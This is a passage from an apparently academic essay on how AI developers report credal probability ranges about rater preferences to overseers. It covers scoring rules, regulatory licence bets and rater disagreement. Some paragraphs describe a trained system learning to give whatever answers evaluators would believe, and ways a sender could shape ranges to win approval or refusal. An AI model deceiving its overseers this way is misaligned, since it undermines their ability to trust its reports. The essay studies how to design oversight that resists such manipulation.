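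But other reports may do just as well. Suppose the decision maker chooses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the squared difference between that number and the outcome. Under the maximin rule, the best choice is 0.5 for every range that includes 50%. A forecaster who believes 40% to 60% would therefore do equally well by reporting exactly 50% or 0 to 100%. If the whole range is above 50%, only its lower end affects the choice. An overseer who always plans for the worst case gives the forecaster no reason to be honest about the rest of the range. Averaging the two ends has a similar flaw, because only the midpoint affects the choice.

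Singh and colleagues close this gap with a random draw. The decision maker waits for the report, draws a weight λ between 0 and 1, and acts on λ times the lower end plus 1 − λ times the upper end. The forecaster knows how likely each weight is, but not which one will come up. If all weights are equally likely and the loss is the squared difference, a forecaster who misstates the lower end by a and the upper end by b loses on average

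(a² + ab + b²) / 3

This penalty is zero only when both ends of the range are reported honestly. For the belief of 40% to 60%, the penalty is 0.003 for reporting exactly 50% and 0.053 for reporting 0 to 100%. They prove that the scheme is strictly proper as long as every weight has some chance of coming up.

To keep the reports honest, the overseer must sometimes act on the more favourable end of the range. A cautious overseer can reduce the chance of this, but that also shrinks the penalty for lying about that end. The proof doesn't apply to an overseer who can only approve or refuse, since reports of 91% and 99% both lead to approval and earn the same reward.

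The forecaster in this scheme also has no other interest in the decision. A developer who states an ε of 0.08 instead of 0.1 raises the lower end of the candour range by about two percentage points, which adds about 0.00015 to the penalty under the formula above. If approval is worth $1 to the developer, the rule prevents the lie only if its largest possible penalty exceeds $6,000.

### Reports that no outcome can check

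A scoring rule needs an observed outcome, but nobody observes what a rater really wants. The overseer could instead score predictions of the rater's next choice. But the hypothesis that the rater wants candour and the hypothesis that the rater wants an imitation of it predict the same choices between candid and flattering answers, so a developer could move any amount of probability from one hypothesis to the other without changing any prediction or payment.

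Training a system to be honest runs into a related problem when facts are hidden from the people asking about them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that rewarding correct answers about such facts may produce a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, provided that the evaluator would make some elsewhere and the training method doesn't favour one fully capable system over another. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every fully capable system gives the evaluator's answers. A person's reward function is also hidden, so a system trained on whether overseers accept its ranges could learn which ranges they find believable.

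If a wide range leads the overseer to block an action, nobody finds out what would have happened, so the range goes unscored. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes rules under which a forecaster gives a separate forecast for each possible action and is scored on the one for the action taken. These rules deal with forecasts that influence the decision, but the forecasts for the actions not taken still go unchecked.

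Other people can recompute a range over priors, which they can't do with a weather forecaster's private belief. Anyone who has the reference prior, the list of reward functions, the rater model, the class of priors and the feedback can calculate both ends. An overseer can require the developer to commit to all of these except the feedback in advance. The developer then can't adjust ε after seeing which value wins approval, though they can still choose a convenient prior at the start.

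### Making developers bet on their claims

Regulators also depend on companies that know more about their systems than they disclose. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose that such companies bet on their own compliance. A provider pays a fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much it can earn based on its system's test results. The regulator offers only licences on which a non-compliant provider can't expect to recover the fee, but a compliant provider should be able to find a profitable one. By applying, a provider reveals its confidence in its system without the regulator having to see the training data or the model's internal workings.

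In one version, the provider's stake starts at the entry fee and changes after each test result by a factor of

1 + λ(h − τ)

where h is the result, τ is the average that the rule requires, and λ is how boldly the provider bets. Suppose a chatbot developer claims that over 90% of raters will choose a polite, correct answer over a blunt, incorrect one. Each new rater who does so gives h = 1, and each who doesn't gives h = 0. If the true share is 95%, the stake grows by an average of 0.05λ per rater. If it is 88%, the stake shrinks by 0.02λ, so the developer would do better to stay out.

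*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proves, as its main theorem, that licences can keep out every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only if the forbidden distributions of test results form a credal set. (This credal set describes what the regulator forbids, not what anyone believes about preferences.) Any mixture of forbidden distributions must therefore be forbidden too. Otherwise, a provider could pass by switching at random between systems that fail.

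Many reasonable rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a reward model must be right at least 80% of the time for each of two groups of raters. One model scores 100% for the first group and 70% for the second, and another does the reverse. A provider that switches between them at random scores 85% for both groups and passes. If the regulator forbids such mixtures, it must also exclude an honest provider whose single model scores 85% for both groups, because the test results look the same. A rule about the weighted average of the two groups' scores would meet the theorem's condition, but a provider could then neglect one group as long as it served the other well.

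In a test on bird photographs, the researchers compared a model that relied too much on the background with one trained to avoid this. The entry fee was 15, and a licence could pay at most 250. The second model earned the maximum, while the first never earned back its fee. A regulator could use the same method to discourage a developer from narrowing a range to win approval, but only for claims that can be tested against new choices by raters.

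### One averaged number

An honest sender must still decide whether to report the range or a single number. The Bayesian argument for a single number is that the overseer must eventually choose, and choosing requires ranking the options. On this view, the designer should average the candidate priors, weighted by their plausibility. Splitting the free tenth equally among the chatbot's three hypotheses gives candour a probability of 95.1% after twenty comparisons, and the overseer approves.

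The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* disputes this argument. Naming a number when forced to doesn't show that someone had a reason to believe it. Equal weights don't help either, because they depend on how the analyst describes the problem, as uniform priors do.

Defenders of precise numbers point to geopolitical forecasting, where the best forecasters' exact probabilities do much better than chance. The essay accepts this record but doubts that it carries over to very different questions. The record is an especially poor guide to inferring hidden preferences, because geopolitical forecasters eventually learn who was right and people inferring hidden preferences don't.

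Averaging can also produce a conclusion that is false under every prior on the list. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can be applied to a person's wishes for accuracy and brevity. Each wish has a probability of 1/3 under one prior and 2/3 under another, and the wishes are independent under both. Under the average of the two priors, each wish has a probability of 1/2, but a person who wants accuracy has a 5/9 probability of wanting brevity, so the wishes are no longer independent. A Bayesian can defend this, because learning that someone wants accuracy is evidence for the second prior. But an overseer who sees only the average can't tell that the link between the wishes comes from uncertainty about which prior is right.

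The essay is about what to believe, and it explicitly sets aside how to report it. A Bayesian who holds one averaged posterior can still report the range to show what that posterior depends on. So even if the case for averaging is right, it is no reason to withhold the range.

### The full range

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes a good argument for reporting the range. A forecast of "rain" suits only people who mind getting wet to the same degree, while a probability lets each person decide according to how much they mind. A range likewise lets each overseer apply their own degree of caution. An overseer of a medical assistant and an overseer of a film recommender could reasonably make different decisions from the same range.

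The essay concedes that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, though less so than one exact probability. The complaint that wide ranges permit almost anything is harder to answer. The essay discusses the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's comparison of a charity that distributes bednets with one that grants wishes to sick children. If the long-run effects of population growth are uncertain enough, each charity looks better under some reasonable prior, so maximality permits choosing either. The essay suggests choosing on other grounds in such cases. An overseer can do this too, for example by following a standing rule against irreversible actions, but then the range hasn't helped with the decision.

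An overseer also can't tell from a range's width why it is wide. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a range can be wide because there is hardly any evidence or because good evidence conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other. The overseer should probably collect more feedback if evidence is scarce and investigate the witnesses if they disagree.

### Only the worst case

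Reporting only the worst case makes sense when a mistake would be irreversible and little is lost by refusing. But cautious bounds already produce many false alarms, and judging each proposal by its own worst case can lead an overseer to turn down a guaranteed gain.

The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example with a coin that could be biased to any degree. Bet A loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The worst expected value of each bet is −10, so an overseer who considers them one at a time refuses both. Accepting both would guarantee a gain of 5. The worst case for A assumes the coin always lands heads, while the worst case for B assumes it always lands tails.

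Elga used the example to argue against imprecise probabilities in general. Other philosophers replied that some decision rules for ranges do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted this in an erratum. The example still counts against sending worst cases separately, because the overseer then has no way to see that the two worst cases here can't both be true.

A report of the worst case alone is also the easiest to manipulate. A sender can add one far-fetched hypothesis to get a refusal or leave one out to get approval. The overseer sees a different number in each case but can't tell why.

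### Adding the prior behind the worst case

A fuller report gives the range along with the reference posterior, the breakdown ε and the prior that produces the worst case. After twenty comparisons, the chatbot's overseer would receive this:

| | Candour is at least 90% likely | Flattery is less than 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Reference posterior | 98.8% | 0.04% |
| Range at ε = 0.1 | 88.0–99.0% | 0.04–0.09% |
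| Breakdown ε | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Worst prior puts the free tenth on | Imitation of candour | Flattery |

The overseer can see that flattery is no longer a concern, that the conclusion about candour is fragile, and that the next comparison should distinguish candour from its imitation. The overseer can also see if the worst prior is one that nobody would hold, such as a spike just outside a credible interval, and can then discount the bound.

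This report makes some kinds of manipulation harder. The breakdown ε doesn't depend on which ε the developer chose for the range, so the developer gains nothing by stating 0.08 instead of 0.1. Halving the reference probability of imitation to 0.5% and giving the other 0.5% to candour raises the breakdown ε only from 0.08 to 0.09. But if the developer deletes imitation from the list and gives its 1% to candour, the breakdown ε rises to 0.96. An overseer should pay more attention to which hypotheses are on the list than to their exact probabilities.

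The strongest objection is that overseers may not use this information well. They might look only at the 98.8%, or take a breakdown ε of 0.08 to mean that the conclusion is 8% likely to be wrong. The experiments on ranges didn't test a report like this one. The report also looks thorough but leaves out errors in the rater model, which could be the larger danger. It would probably suit an engineer or a safety board, who can order new comparisons, better than a user who only has to confirm a purchase. For that user, software could turn the report into a question about what they want.

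### One uncertain person or many who disagree

All four reports can mislead if they combine ignorance about one person with disagreement among people. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes this confusion in how researchers interpret the probabilities that language models assign to labels. Some read them as the model's confidence, others as the share of people who would choose each label. Equal probabilities could therefore mean either that every label is reasonable or that the prediction is worthless. The paper recommends representing the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

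A credal set is a set of probabilities that can represent either one person's unsettled opinion or the differing opinions of a committee, and Singh, Chau and Muandet allow both readings. The two are easy to confuse because the mathematics is the same. But a range for one person contains at most one correct value. When people disagree, several values are correct, each for different people, and the worst case describes someone's actual preferences.

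Disagreement among raters can also make the range misleadingly narrow. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), reward models usually treat variation in labels as noise, so the only uncertainty left in the reward comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose half of all raters strongly prefer answer A and half strongly prefer B. After 10,000 comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model would put the difference in their scores between about −0.04 and 0.04. An overseer would conclude that the raters don't care which answer they get, even though they all have strong preferences.

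*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that no test based only on anonymous choices can tell apart three possible populations in which 70% of answers favour A. In the first, everyone leans towards A and chooses it 70% of the time. In the second, 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B. In the third, 40% always choose A, while the other 60% have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. A designer should average out the noise in the first case, offer different answers to different people in the second, and find a better question for many people in the third.

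Asking the same person twice helps distinguish the three populations. Two different raters would disagree 42% of the time in all three, but one rater asked twice would give conflicting answers 42% of the time in the first, never in the second, and 30% of the time in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates measures lasting disagreement exactly, and that letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference. They tested this only in simulations. Real raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

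More feedback narrows a range that comes from ignorance, but if the range comes from disagreement between people, more feedback only measures the disagreement more precisely. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts disagreed when they rated the safety of AI for mental health, and describes the disagreement as a difference in their professional frameworks and values. When people disagree in this way, someone has to decide whose views count and how much.

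Training a reward model on different people's judgments settles how to weigh their preferences, without anyone noticing. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains that when raters differ, a Bradley–Terry model may not rank answers by their average value to people. Suppose 60% of raters score A two points above B, and 40% score B four points above A. With Bradley–Terry noise, raters choose A about 54% of the time, so the model ranks A first, even though B's average score is 0.4 points higher. No choice of prior can settle which ranking is right, because the two rankings give different weight to strong preferences.

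Combining the two kinds of uncertainty can still be useful inside a system. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement between models and disagreement between annotators in a single filter that gives less weight to unreliable rewards. With noisy annotations, the filtered system had almost no safety violations, while violations under the standard methods rose steadily with the noise. A combined filter may be enough for a system that only has to slow down, but an overseer needs to know why a reward is doubtful in order to choose a remedy.

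The maximin rule protects one person against the designer's mistakes when it is applied to priors, but when it is applied to people it favours whoever would fare worst, and an overseer might reject that view of fairness. A report could instead state that about 70% of users want short answers, with a range of 65% to 75% over the class of priors, and that the probability for this particular user is between 40% and 90%. Surveying more users would narrow the first range, but the system would probably have to ask this user before the second narrowed much.
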